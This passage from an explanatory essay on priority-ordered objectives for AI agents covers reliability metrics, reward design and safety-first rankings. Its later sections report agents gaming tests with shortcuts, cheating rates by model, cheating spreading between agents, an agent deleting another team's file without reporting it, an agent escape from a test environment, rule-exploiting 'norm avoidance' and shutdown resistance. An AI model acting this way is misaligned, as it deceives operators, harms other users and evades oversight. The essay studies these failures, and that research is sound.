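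Running many separate tests also produces false alarms. With 20 task types and a 5% error rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Kübler and colleagues use a test based on the worst drop on any benchmark, adjusted for the number of benchmarks. It flagged one variant that had lost only 0.1 points overall and that the pooled test had not flagged. They tested 17 variants, so a single flag could be chance, but it would justify more runs on the affected benchmark.

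### Success on every trial

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in consistency. For example, one might succeed with probability 0.9 on every task, while another always completes 90% of the tasks and never completes the rest.

| | Variable agent | Consistent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success on an average run | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Success at least once in three runs | 0.999 | 0.90 |
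| Success in all three runs | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Success in all eight runs | 0.43 | 0.90 |

Pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k runs, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that it succeeds in all k. If the agent succeeds at task i with probability pᵢ, pass^k is the average of pᵢᵏ over the tasks. For a given average success rate, pass^k is lowest when every task has the same probability of success.

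The variable agent is better when failures can be detected and retried, while the consistent agent is better for a customer who makes the same request every week. The consistent agent's failures are also easier to handle, because the operator can learn which tasks to give to a person. Under a success-first ordering based on averages, the two agents tie on success, so the one that uses fewer resources ranks higher. An operator who follows this ordering can therefore replace a consistent agent with a variable one while the reported success rate stays at 90%.

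### What recent tests found

The low scores in *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) show how much these measures can differ. Each of its 100 tasks is a working day in a simulated organisation, where language models play the agent's colleagues. To pass, the agent has to do the work without deciding, promising or sharing anything it isn't authorised to. Barres and colleagues tested 11 models, nine of them at two levels of reasoning effort, with three runs per task.

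The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort, passed 68% of single runs. Over three runs of each task, it passed 84% of tasks at least once but only 50% all three times. If all tasks had been equally hard, these figures would have been about 97% and 32%, so its failures were partly random and partly concentrated on certain tasks. When asked to reschedule a television programme, for example, it passed one run and failed the other two by offering an advertiser a slot that the sales manager had not approved.

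These percentages are for hard tasks, because Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed. The cost comparison is more general. The cost per passing run ranged from $0.38 to $14.67, and 14 of the 20 combinations of model and effort had a cheaper alternative that passed at least as often.

Consistency has also improved slowly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over about two years, running each task five times. Their score for consistent outcomes averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, so a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. The variable agent above would score 0.64 and the consistent one 1. But with only five runs per task, chance raises the score, so an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average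 0.2 instead of 0.

Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness to changes, and the agent's ability to predict its own failures. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. A cheaper model can therefore succeed less often on average but behave more consistently.

One of the two benchmarks was τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Measured accuracy was clearly higher on those 26 than on the full set. Extra runs would not have corrected for these errors, because every run repeats them.

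### Paying for more reasoning

Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much computation they use before acting. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), higher effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) varied the setting for eight models on four benchmarks. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On one benchmark of software repairs, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost per such task rose from $0.27 to $1.24.

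Higher effort usually solved more tasks in total, but it also failed on some that lower effort had solved. Raising GPT-5.6-sol from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, gained 5 tasks and lost 8, so the total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. This is only weak evidence of harm, because if both settings were equally reliable, 8 or more losses among 13 changed results would occur 29% of the time. Sun and colleagues ran each of these tasks only once per setting. In a smaller study with four runs, they found that such reversals were about as common as expected by chance.

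On one set of tasks, GPT-5.6-luna made about four times as many calls with reasoning switched off as it did at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much, so switching reasoning off did not always save money. A better policy was to start at the lowest effort and raise it only after a check found a failure. This policy matched or exceeded the success rate of the highest fixed effort for every model and benchmark, and cost less for most of the proprietary models.

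Costs can also differ widely between whole agents. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), two coding agents produced work of comparable quality at median costs of $0.60 and $4.19.

### Losses that took weeks to trace

In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of its coding agent, Claude Code, from high to medium. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Anthropic wanted to shorten delays that made the program appear frozen. LeadDev reports that a bug introduced on 26 March also made the agent repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning, and that an instruction added on 16 April limited its text between tool calls to 25 words. The limit measurably reduced coding quality, and Anthropic removed it after four days.

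Users noticed that something was wrong, but their complaints were hard to interpret because each change affected different users at different times. Anthropic had fixed all three problems by 20 April and acknowledged that lowering the default effort had been a mistake. The underlying model had not changed, so a test of the model alone would have found nothing. A non-inferiority test of the complete agent before each release might have caught the losses, if it had used enough tasks. If a change lowers success from 70% to 67%, an unpaired test needs about 3,800 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

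Operators who can't pay people to check so many runs may ask a language model to judge them. Barres and colleagues gave five models the records of 446 runs, without the list of things to check, and asked whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five recognised only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. They approved both runs with the unauthorised offer to the advertiser on every reading. If such a judge raised no false alarms, an agent that failed on 10% of its tasks would appear to fail on only 2% to 4%.

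## Training a model on ordered rewards

An operator can test a few finished plans and pick one, but the policy inside a language model is far too large to compute or compare with every alternative. The model's parameters, often billions of numbers, determine what it does in each situation. Reinforcement learning adjusts them by trial and error. The model attempts tasks, a program gives each attempt a score called a reward, and training makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. To put task success before resource cost, a developer has to build that priority into the rewards or into how training uses them.

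### Learning values or learning a policy

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) does the second of these in two versions. Like lexicographic value iteration, the value-based version filters actions first by their value for success, with a tolerance τ, and then by their value for savings. But the agent has to learn these values from experience. It corrects its estimates after each step and occasionally acts at random to keep testing actions that look bad.

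Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent learns a lexicographically optimal policy in a finite MDP under certain conditions. Two of the conditions are that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and that τ is positive but smaller than the smallest difference between the values of two actions. This must mean the smallest non-zero difference, since a tie would otherwise rule out every τ. Nobody knows this difference before training. For any larger τ and a discount factor γ, the long-run loss on the first reward is at most τ/(1 − γ), as Wray and colleagues found for known MDPs.

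The policy-gradient version adjusts the parameters directly. It first raises the average success reward, then more slowly raises the second reward while holding the first within a small tolerance of the level it reached. The method amounts to a weighted score in which the weight on success is adjusted automatically during training, like the voucher penalty of Gao and colleagues. Its guarantees are those of the underlying learning algorithm. If that algorithm finds only a local optimum, the ordering preserves only the success rate that training reached, which may be well below the best possible.

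Both guarantees apply only at the end of training. Until then, the value-based learner has to keep trying every action, including the one that deletes a file with no backup. The policy-gradient learner can fall below its required level before the multiplier has grown enough to correct it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms do not guarantee safety during learning. A developer therefore needs a training environment where failures do no harm.

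Skalse and colleagues ranked safety first and task reward second in their experiments. On a grid with unsafe squares, the value-based method was the safest but earned no reward. At a simulated road junction, no method learned to collide less often than a random driver, yet they all got better at reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. The same behaviour would be less desirable under a success-first ordering, because an agent that cannot learn to complete a task would still learn to use fewer resources, and the operator would see resource use fall.

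### Removing conflicts from each update

*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the multiplier with a geometric constraint on the direction of each update. For each objective i, it computes the gradient gᵢ, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that objective fastest. A small step in direction d lowers objective i if the product gᵢ · d is negative. The method starts from the gradient of the lowest-priority objective and finds the closest direction d for which gᵢ · d is not negative for any higher-priority objective.

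Suppose a model has two parameters, with a success gradient of (1, 0) and a savings gradient of (−1, 1). Their dot product is −1, so following the savings gradient would lower success. The closest direction that does not lower success is (0, 1), which leaves success unchanged and still saves resources. With more objectives, the method uses Dykstra's algorithm, which corrects the direction for one objective after another until all the conditions hold. With three objectives, the algorithm took 0.93 milliseconds per update, compared with 18.3 milliseconds for the fastest general-purpose solver.

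The direction (0, 1) does not raise success either. Qiu and colleagues therefore randomly choose how many of the top objectives to include before each update. With two objectives, about half of the updates optimise success alone.

A second weakness is that the method leaves success unchanged only for infinitely small steps. Its convergence theorem limits the step size to 2gᵢ · d/(Lᵢ‖d‖²), where Lᵢ measures how sharply objective i curves. But whenever the method has removed a conflict, gᵢ · d is zero for at least one higher-priority objective, so the permitted step size is zero. Any nonzero step may therefore lower success slightly, and only the updates devoted to success can make up the loss.

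In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to stay on a map, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, in that order of priority. After a million steps, the robot trained with the full method met all three objectives, with an average goal score of 427. The robot trained with the policy-gradient method of Skalse and colleagues scored 740 because it cut through the obstacle. When the random choice of objectives was removed from the full method, the robot also cut through the obstacle and scored 704.

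A second experiment trained a simulated humanoid to stay upright first, move forward second and limit its effort third. Compared with ordinary training on a weighted sum, effort fell from 27 to 16 and the forward score rose from 62 to 108, but the score for staying upright fell from 571 to 543, a drop within the variation between the five runs. Qiu and colleagues attribute the drop to the share of training spent on the other objectives. Ranking an objective first therefore does not ensure the highest score on it.

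### Learning from specialists

Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, apply an ordering to language models. They first train specialist copies of a model, each on a different reward, and then use these to teach a single student:

1. The student writes eight answers to each maths problem.
2. The method checks each answer against the objectives in order and assigns it to the specialist for the first one it fails. A wrong answer goes to the specialist in correct reasoning, however short it is. Only an answer that passes the earlier checks can go to the conciseness specialist.
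3. At each token, the method compares the specialist's correction with those of higher-priority specialists and removes the parts that oppose them.
4. The student shifts its token probabilities towards the corrected target. An answer that passes every check has no teacher.

The student had about 30 billion parameters and was tested on three sets of competition problems. With two specialists, its accuracy rose from 71.1% to 74.5%, matching the accuracy specialist's. It also closed 46.9% of the gap in conciseness between the starting model and the conciseness specialist.

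Little of that second gain came from the conciseness specialist, because the accuracy specialist alone had closed 39.2% of the gap. Step 3 had a higher-priority specialist to compare with in only 0.6% of answers. In this set-up, those are the answers assigned to the conciseness specialist, so it taught almost nothing. Jang and colleagues warn of this effect, which they call starvation. It corresponds, in training, to the rarity of exact ties.

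With four specialists and five objectives, the student kept 90.6% of the best specialist's gain in accuracy. Without step 3, it kept 54.0%. When the method assigned specialists at random, the student was less accurate than the starting model. The first two figures have standard errors of 13 to 15 percentage points and come from one training run each. Jang and colleagues call the method a local heuristic and do not claim that it finds the lexicographic optimum.

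### Rewarding short answers only when they are right

A simpler method needs no specialists or projections. It rewards a short or low-resource answer, or penalises a long one, only if the answer is right. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common formula, in which a right answer gets a reward of 1 − γ × length and a wrong one gets 0, where γ is here a small penalty per token. A plain length penalty also subtracts γ × length from the reward for wrong answers.

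On hard tasks, a plain penalty can mean that a model earns the most reward by giving up. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 per thousand tokens and a model can approach a hard problem in three ways.

| Approach | Success probability | Tokens | Average reward, plain penalty | Average reward, right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at once | 0.02 | about 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Short attempt | 0.20 | 4,000 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
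| Long attempt | 0.30 | 10,000 | −0.20 | 0.15 |

The plain penalty, which is a weighted score, gives a higher reward for guessing than for working through a hard problem. On an easy problem that takes 2,000 tokens and succeeds 95% of the time, the same penalty subtracts 0.10 and leaves an average reward of 0.85, so the model would still do the work. Average success may therefore look acceptable even though the model has stopped trying on hard problems.

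Common training algorithms make this worse by comparing several answers to the same problem. If all of them are wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, so a plain penalty trains the model to give shorter wrong answers. With the conditional penalty, they all earn 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

Three experiments compare the two kinds of reward on mathematics.

| Test | Measure | Before training | Length reward on all answers | Length reward on right answers only |
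|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME competition, 7 billion parameters | Accuracy | 55.4% | 53.1% | 57.7% |
| | Answers over 4,000 tokens | 85.6% | 0.2% | 12.3% |
| Five benchmarks, 1.5 billion parameters | Accuracy | 58.9% | 60.2% | 63.3% |
| | Average tokens | 4,765 | 4,658 | 2,710 |
| Three competitions, 30 billion parameters | Accuracy | 71.1% | 55.9% | 73.4% |
| | Conciseness score | 0.785 | 0.886 | 0.799 |

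*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides the first comparison. Its plain reward gave 1 point for a right answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The model learned to give short answers within about 100 training steps, and its accuracy dropped at first. Cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit. The condition was more effective, but its benefit depended on the training algorithm. With the widely used algorithm GRPO, the condition raised accuracy on AIME from 50.2% to 53.3% but lowered accuracy by about one point on three of the other four benchmarks.

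Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the second comparison in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*. Here the plain reward barely shortened the answers. They attribute this to conflicting signals, because a short wrong answer could receive about as much reward as a long right one. Compared with training without a length reward, which gave 62.4% accuracy at 3,974 tokens, the conditional reward saved about a third of the tokens without losing accuracy.

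The third comparison, from Jang and colleagues, shows the largest difference but is the least controlled, because the two models were also trained with different algorithms and the condition also applied to a reward for good reasoning. With the plain reward, average length fell from 16,300 tokens to 6,200. Weighting correctness 25 times as heavily brought accuracy back only to 70.0%, below the starting model's. *Think Right* (2025) reports a similar collapse in accuracy when training simply favoured shorter answers.

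However, the condition does not give success strict priority. In the example with three approaches, it favours the short attempt over the long one, although the long one succeeds more often. Like conditional cost, it also leaves out the cost of failed runs, so a wrong answer earns 0 whether it took 100 tokens or 100,000.

One remedy is to reduce the penalty on hard problems. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that estimates difficulty from the share of sampled answers that are correct. If this method cut the penalty in the example to 0.01 per thousand tokens, the reward would be 0.27 for the long attempt and 0.19 for the short one. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes another method, which penalises length only after the model reaches a target accuracy. This is a success floor applied during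 training. All of these methods need a reliable way to check answers that the model cannot learn to game.

### Testing whether a reward keeps its order

A developer may call a reward lexicographic even though its formula is not. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a small language model to write research proposals. A second model checks each proposal against five primary criteria, such as feasibility and method, and four secondary ones, such as writing and length. If a proposal meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of criteria it meets, primary and secondary.

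| Primary criteria met | Lowest reward | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

A proposal that meets three primary criteria and all the secondary ones earns 7, but a perfect proposal earns only 5. Fixing a fourth primary fault can therefore cut the reward from 7 to 4. A proposal that fails every primary criterion can also tie with one that meets four.

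Unless the training code differs from the printed formula, this probably affected the trained model. Judging by its scores on each criterion, and assuming the criteria are independent, about a third of its revised proposals would meet four or more primary criteria and lose their secondary points. *EvoIdeator* explains the model's weak scores for innovation and length as the expected result of putting scientific rigour first. That explanation does not fit the first drafts, because by the same calculation only about one in 300 would meet four primary criteria, and the formula weights every criterion equally for the rest.

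The fault is easy to find with a simple test, which works for any ordered reward:

1. List the possible levels of the first objective, such as right and wrong.
2. For each level, find the lowest and highest total reward that an output can earn.
3. Check that the lowest reward at each level is above the highest reward at the level below.

A reward of five points per primary criterion and one per secondary criterion would preserve the priority order, because four secondary criteria together earn less than one primary criterion. Liu and colleagues' plain reward does not preserve it, because a long right answer and a short wrong one both earn 1. Their conditional version does, because a right answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

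If a right answer earns 1 − γ × length and a wrong one earns 0, any right answer longer than 1/γ tokens earns less than a wrong one. At γ = 0.0001, for example, a right answer of 12,000 tokens would earn −0.2. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that accuracy collapsed when a large penalty pushed the reward for long right answers towards zero, and that a wider gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers kept accuracy stable.

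Some formulas measure length relative to other answers. In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025), a right answer loses up to α points for each standard deviation by which it exceeds the average length of the right answers. Among 16 right answers, the longest can be at most √15 (about 3.9) standard deviations above the average length. The order is therefore safe in a group of 16 if α is below about 0.26.

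A reward that passes the test can still favour a less reliable policy, as GUBS can, because training maximises the average reward. If wrong answers earn 0 and right ones earn between a and b, the favoured policy's success rate can be as low as a/b times that of another policy. For the conditional reward of Liu and colleagues, a/b is 1/2. Long answers that are right 90% of the time earn 0.9 on average, while short answers that are right 50% of the time earn 1.0. Limiting the possible loss to 1% of the success rate means keeping the bonus for brevity to at most about 1% of the reward for being right.

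The developer has to apply this limit to the rewards that training actually uses. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues rescales each reward separately before adding them up, so a bonus of 0.01 has the same effect as a bonus of 1. With this algorithm, the developer can reduce the influence of length only by giving its reward a smaller weight after the rescaling.

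## What the success test leaves out, and safety ranked above success

A priority ordering protects success only as the operator measures it. For most agents, success means passing a check, such as running a test suite without failures or getting a grader's approval. An agent can pass the check without completing the task, or pass it in a way that causes harm the check does not cover.

### Passing the check without doing the work

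Suppose a coding agent succeeds when its code passes a set of tests. Honest work uses 3 units of resources and passes with probability 0.97, like Medium in the four-plan table. The agent can instead write code that detects the tests and returns the expected outputs. This shortcut uses 0.2 units and always passes, but it fixes nothing.

| | Honest work | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of passing | 0.97 | 1 |
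| Cost | 3 | 0.2 |
| Bugs fixed in 1,000 tasks | 970 | 0 |

The shortcut beats honest work on both measures the operator tracks, so the success-first ordering, the cost-first ordering and any weighted score all rank it higher. Budgets, success floors and tolerances don't fix this, and more trial runs would only confirm the shortcut's 100% pass rate. An operator whose agent switched to the shortcut would see reliability rise and the bill fall.

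If honest work also passed every time, it would tie with the shortcut on success. The second stage would then select the shortcut because it uses fewer resources, and the bugs would go unfixed.

Now suppose that a reviewer detects half of all shortcuts and counts them as failures. An agent that always uses the shortcut then passes with probability 0.5, so the success-first ordering ranks it below an honest agent, which passes with probability 0.97. But an agent can pass more often than either by working honestly, running the tests, and using the shortcut only if they fail. This policy passes with probability 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.985. In 1,000 tasks, it fixes 970 bugs, gets caught 15 times, and leaves 15 bugs that the operator believes are fixed, whereas an honest agent would have reported all 30 failures.

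Fining the agent for each detected shortcut would not deter it under a success-first ordering, because cost matters only between policies that tie on success. Under a weighted score, a fine works if it is large enough, here roughly the value of a completed task. An operator who wants strict priority for success has to either detect every shortcut or rank avoiding cheating above success.

### How often agents cheat

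Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines it as passing a task's checks while violating its intent. It is hard to measure because human inspectors and language-model judges both miss some cases. Efroni plants shortcuts in Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives cheating rates for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. Four of the figures in the table come from the tracker, and the other four from the same test as reported in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

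| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

An operator who compared the first and last of these models by pass rate alone could easily rank them in the wrong order. But the rates depend on the scenarios, and an operator's own tasks may offer more or fewer shortcuts.

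*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that counts three kinds of behaviour as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A check that measured only free space would have counted this as a success.

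Somewhat older models also cheated in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which asked them to find a hidden "flag" while staying within set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, over 475 runs each. The differences between the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. CyberScoop reports that cheating was unrelated to capability, so buying a stronger model would not necessarily reduce it. The models also often failed to acknowledge cheating, so an operator can't rely on an agent's own account.

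Cheating can spread between agents that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Among those that saw a cheat an AI reviewer had rejected, 34% still cheated. Cheating also carried over to a new problem, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record.

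In networks of 256 agents, Vaid found that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others. Testing a single agent can therefore badly underestimate cheating in a team. A Markov decision process (MDP) for such a team would need to include the agents' shared record in its state. Rejecting a cheat also seems insufficient if the other agents can still read it.

### Harm outside the task

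An agent can also complete its task honestly and do damage on the way. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that accompanies a 2026 report on frontier risks, lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its remit and tried to hide what it was doing. InternetUA reported that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

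A much larger collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, contains 3,607 user reports, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. Only 6.0% involved reward hacking, while 43.4% involved overeagerness and 17.2% destructive actions. About 3.4% described severe harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and we can't calculate a rate per task from them because nobody knows how many tasks went well. They suggest that a better success test would address only a small part of what users complain about.

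One response is to add a third objective and rank it first. The agent first maximises the probability of causing no harm, then maximises the probability of success, and finally minimises cost.

### Why the safest policies are easier to describe

To rank safety above success, the model needs a set of harmful states separate from failure, because an agent that gives up has failed but may have harmed nobody. A policy is safe to the extent that it avoids those harmful states.

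Busatto-Gaston and colleagues treat this case in the second half of their paper. Let W(s) be the highest probability, from state s, of avoiding the harmful states forever. As in the method for success, they keep an action only if the average W of the next state equals W of the current one. They prove (Theorem 2) that the safest policies are exactly those that use only kept actions. This is stronger than the result for success, where the kept actions also allow useless policies, such as rereading the code forever.

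If a policy uses only kept actions, the average of W after any number of steps still equals W(s₀), its value at the start. W is 0 in a harmful state and at most 1 anywhere else. The probability that the agent has caused no harm so far is therefore at least W(s₀) at every step, so the agent avoids harm for ever with at least that probability. No policy can do better, because W(s₀) is the maximum probability of avoiding harm for ever.

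For success, the same calculation gives an upper limit instead of a lower one. Val is 1 at the goal but also positive in states on the way there. An average of 0.8 can therefore come entirely from states where the agent has not yet succeeded, and if it keeps rereading, it never will. Safety doesn't have this problem, because an agent that postpones harm forever has avoided it.

Under the exact result, a filter that blocks every action that lowers W makes any agent behind it as safe as possible, even one that learns by trial and error or chooses badly. Researchers call this approach shielding. The filter permits no losses, so small ones can't add up as they do with a tolerance per step. However, the filter requires the current state and the true value of W, and few operators have either for a coding agent with access to a live system.

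Busatto-Gaston and colleagues' second objective is the average reward per step, counting only runs that stay safe. This suits an agent that runs continuously. To rank safety, success and speed in that order, they first remove every action that lowers the probability of staying safe, then apply the two-stage method for success to what remains. Only the safety pruning describes the best policies exactly.

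### Safety rules for services

De Giacomo and colleagues adapt the safety construction to their orchestrator of services. A temporal logic formula now states a rule that must hold after every step, and every service must stay in an acceptable state throughout. The method finds the orchestrator with the lowest average cost per step among those most likely to keep the rule, again counting only runs that keep it.

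In the garden example, the rule is never to pluck the fruit. The only thing robot 3 can do from its starting state is pluck, so the best orchestrator uses only robots 1 and 2. An orchestrator could follow this rule without accomplishing anything, by forever repeating whichever permitted action uses the fewest resources. The designer can't add to the rule that the garden must eventually be clean, because a safety rule has to hold from the start, when nobody has cleaned anything yet, so useful work needs a separate objective.

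In one respect, safety is easier to establish than success. De Giacomo and colleagues state that an orchestrator keeps the safety rule in every possible run exactly when it keeps it with probability one. The corresponding claim about success fails when a service can stay pending forever, but the safety claim is correct because any violation happens after a finite number of steps and so has a positive probability. Whether perfect safety is achievable therefore depends only on which outcomes are possible, so the operator doesn't have to estimate how likely they are. If some risk is unavoidable, those estimates matter again.

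### Adding an opponent

Some of what happens to an agent is deliberate rather than random. For example, an attacker may plant instructions in a web page, chosen to do the most damage. Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives*, study models in which an opponent picks the action in some states. Each objective is to reach certain states or to avoid others, and the objectives can be ranked in any order. The opponent can also represent imprecisely known transition probabilities.

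These games provably have a definite value, meaning that the agent can guarantee the same result whichever player has to commit to a strategy first. The agent never needs to choose at random, and it has to remember only which objectives it has already met or violated. For a fixed number of objectives, the problem is in the same complexity class as for one objective, where yes and no answers both have short proofs that a computer can check quickly.

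Their algorithm also removes actions one objective at a time, and it meets the problem of postponement in a new form. In their worked example, reaching a target comes first and avoiding a danger zone comes second. At one point, the agent has three choices:

| Choice | Reaches the target | Avoids the danger zone |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 1/2 | 0 |
| Second gamble | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Go back one state, for ever | 0 | 1 |

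The second gamble is best. But going back once does not lower the chance of success, since the agent returns to the same choice, so a filter on single actions keeps that option. If a second stage then maximised safety, the agent would go back for ever and never reach the target. Chatterjee and colleagues prevent this with an additional reachability condition. Ranking safety first avoids this particular problem, because the next stage maximises success, and delay does not increase the chance of success.

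The guarantee for lower-ranked objectives holds only against an opponent who does as much harm as possible before trying to block the task. Suppose the game's value is 0.99 for safety and 0.90 for success. An attacker who causes slightly less harm, leaving safety at 0.995, may be able to reduce success to zero. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the ordering considers success only when safety is tied, and 0.995 is better than 0.99. An operator who fears sabotage more than damage would need to calculate the worst case for success separately.

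### When doing nothing is safest

An agent that ranks safety strictly above success often can't attempt the task. Suppose the agent can either fix a bug directly on a live system or test its fix on a copy first, and harm means losing customer data.

| Plan | Probability of harm | Success probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy | 0.0001 | 0.95 | 5 |
| Live | 0.002 | 0.97 | 3 |

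The strict ordering selects Nothing, and would do so even if Copy always succeeded and caused harm only once in a billion runs. Huemer criticises the same zero tolerance when it is applied to failure rather than harm. As with the cost-first ordering, the operator would at least notice the problem at once.

The alternative is to set a safety floor, the lowest acceptable probability of avoiding harm, and maximise success above it. With a floor of 0.999, Live is too dangerous and Copy is acceptable. But if the optimiser may choose between them at random, it lowers safety to the floor, just as it lowers success to a success floor. It assigns 47% of tasks to Live, which raises the success probability from 0.95 to about 0.96. Over 10,000 tasks, about 95 more succeed, and ten lose data instead of one.

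An operator who thinks that is a bad trade can instead require a success probability of at least 0.95 and then minimise harm, which selects Copy. This rule also needs an upper limit on harm, in case the only way to reach the required success is dangerous. Whichever limit the operator chooses should apply to the whole run, since small risks at each step add up.

A floor also requires evidence that an action meets it. Showing with 95% confidence that Copy causes harm in fewer than one run in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without harm. The strict ordering still needs evidence to support the model's assumptions about which actions carry no risk.

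Strict priority works well when many useful plans carry no risk of the listed harm. If the agent has no access to customer data, every plan has zero risk of losing it, so the plans can be ranked by success alone. Permissions and isolated environments can create such ties more dependably than an optimiser can. They can also fail, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, and a model that assigns zero probability to an escape will leave that risk out when it ranks plans.

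### Harms that nobody listed

A safety objective covers only the harms in its definition. Suppose the agent in the last example could also use the shortcut that recognises the tests. The shortcut loses no customer data, so it ties with Nothing on safety, and it passes every test, so it beats Nothing on success. The strict ordering has already excluded Copy and Live for their small risks, so it selects the shortcut, even though the shortcut fixes nothing.

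Ranking safety first can therefore make cheating more likely. Honest work on a real system usually carries some risk, while a shortcut may carry none that the definition of safety covers. A safety floor of 0.999 wouldn't help either, because the shortcut meets it and has the highest pass rate. The operator has to list cheating as a harm, which requires some way of detecting it.

Agents can also exploit the wording of a rule. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance and compares it with reward hacking. Rules often have exceptions, and an agent may learn to create the conditions for one. For instance, an agent that is allowed to delete files only when the disk is full can fill the disk first. It then complies with the rule at every step, so its measured safety stays perfect.

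### Deference to human oversight

Since no list of harms is complete, some researchers rank human control first instead. An AI system is corrigible if it remains open to correction and shutdown. Soares and colleagues' 2015 definition requires it to shut down when asked, leave the off switch alone, avoid causing its own shutdown, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursue its task.

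Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that an ordinary task reward can't produce all this. Suppose that shutdown earns nothing from then on, that some disastrous states still earn a positive reward, and that the agent can tamper with its reward to make it permanently high. An agent that maximises total reward will then resist shutdown and tamper. Nayebi proposes five separate scores, in order of priority:

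1. **Deference:** waiting for a human decision before acting.
2. **Switch access:** keeping the off switch working.
3. **Truthfulness:** making only true statements.
4. **Low impact:** avoiding actions that change what the agent could later achieve.
5. **Task reward:** doing the job, with an upper limit on the score.

In the basic model, the assistant chooses once among three moves: disabling the switch and acting, proposing the action and waiting, or shutting itself down. Waiting earns +1 for deference and the other two moves earn −1. Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits, tells the truth and leaves the switch working. Shutting down scores as badly as acting without permission, so doing nothing isn't the safest choice here. Ranking deference first therefore avoids the paralysis that strict safety can cause, provided the human says yes.

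The five scores can be added into a single number with weights large enough to preserve their priority order, because every score has a limit. If the task reward lies between −1 and 1 and the smallest impact penalty is 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are large enough. If the smallest penalty is 0.001, the weight on low impact has to exceed 2,000.

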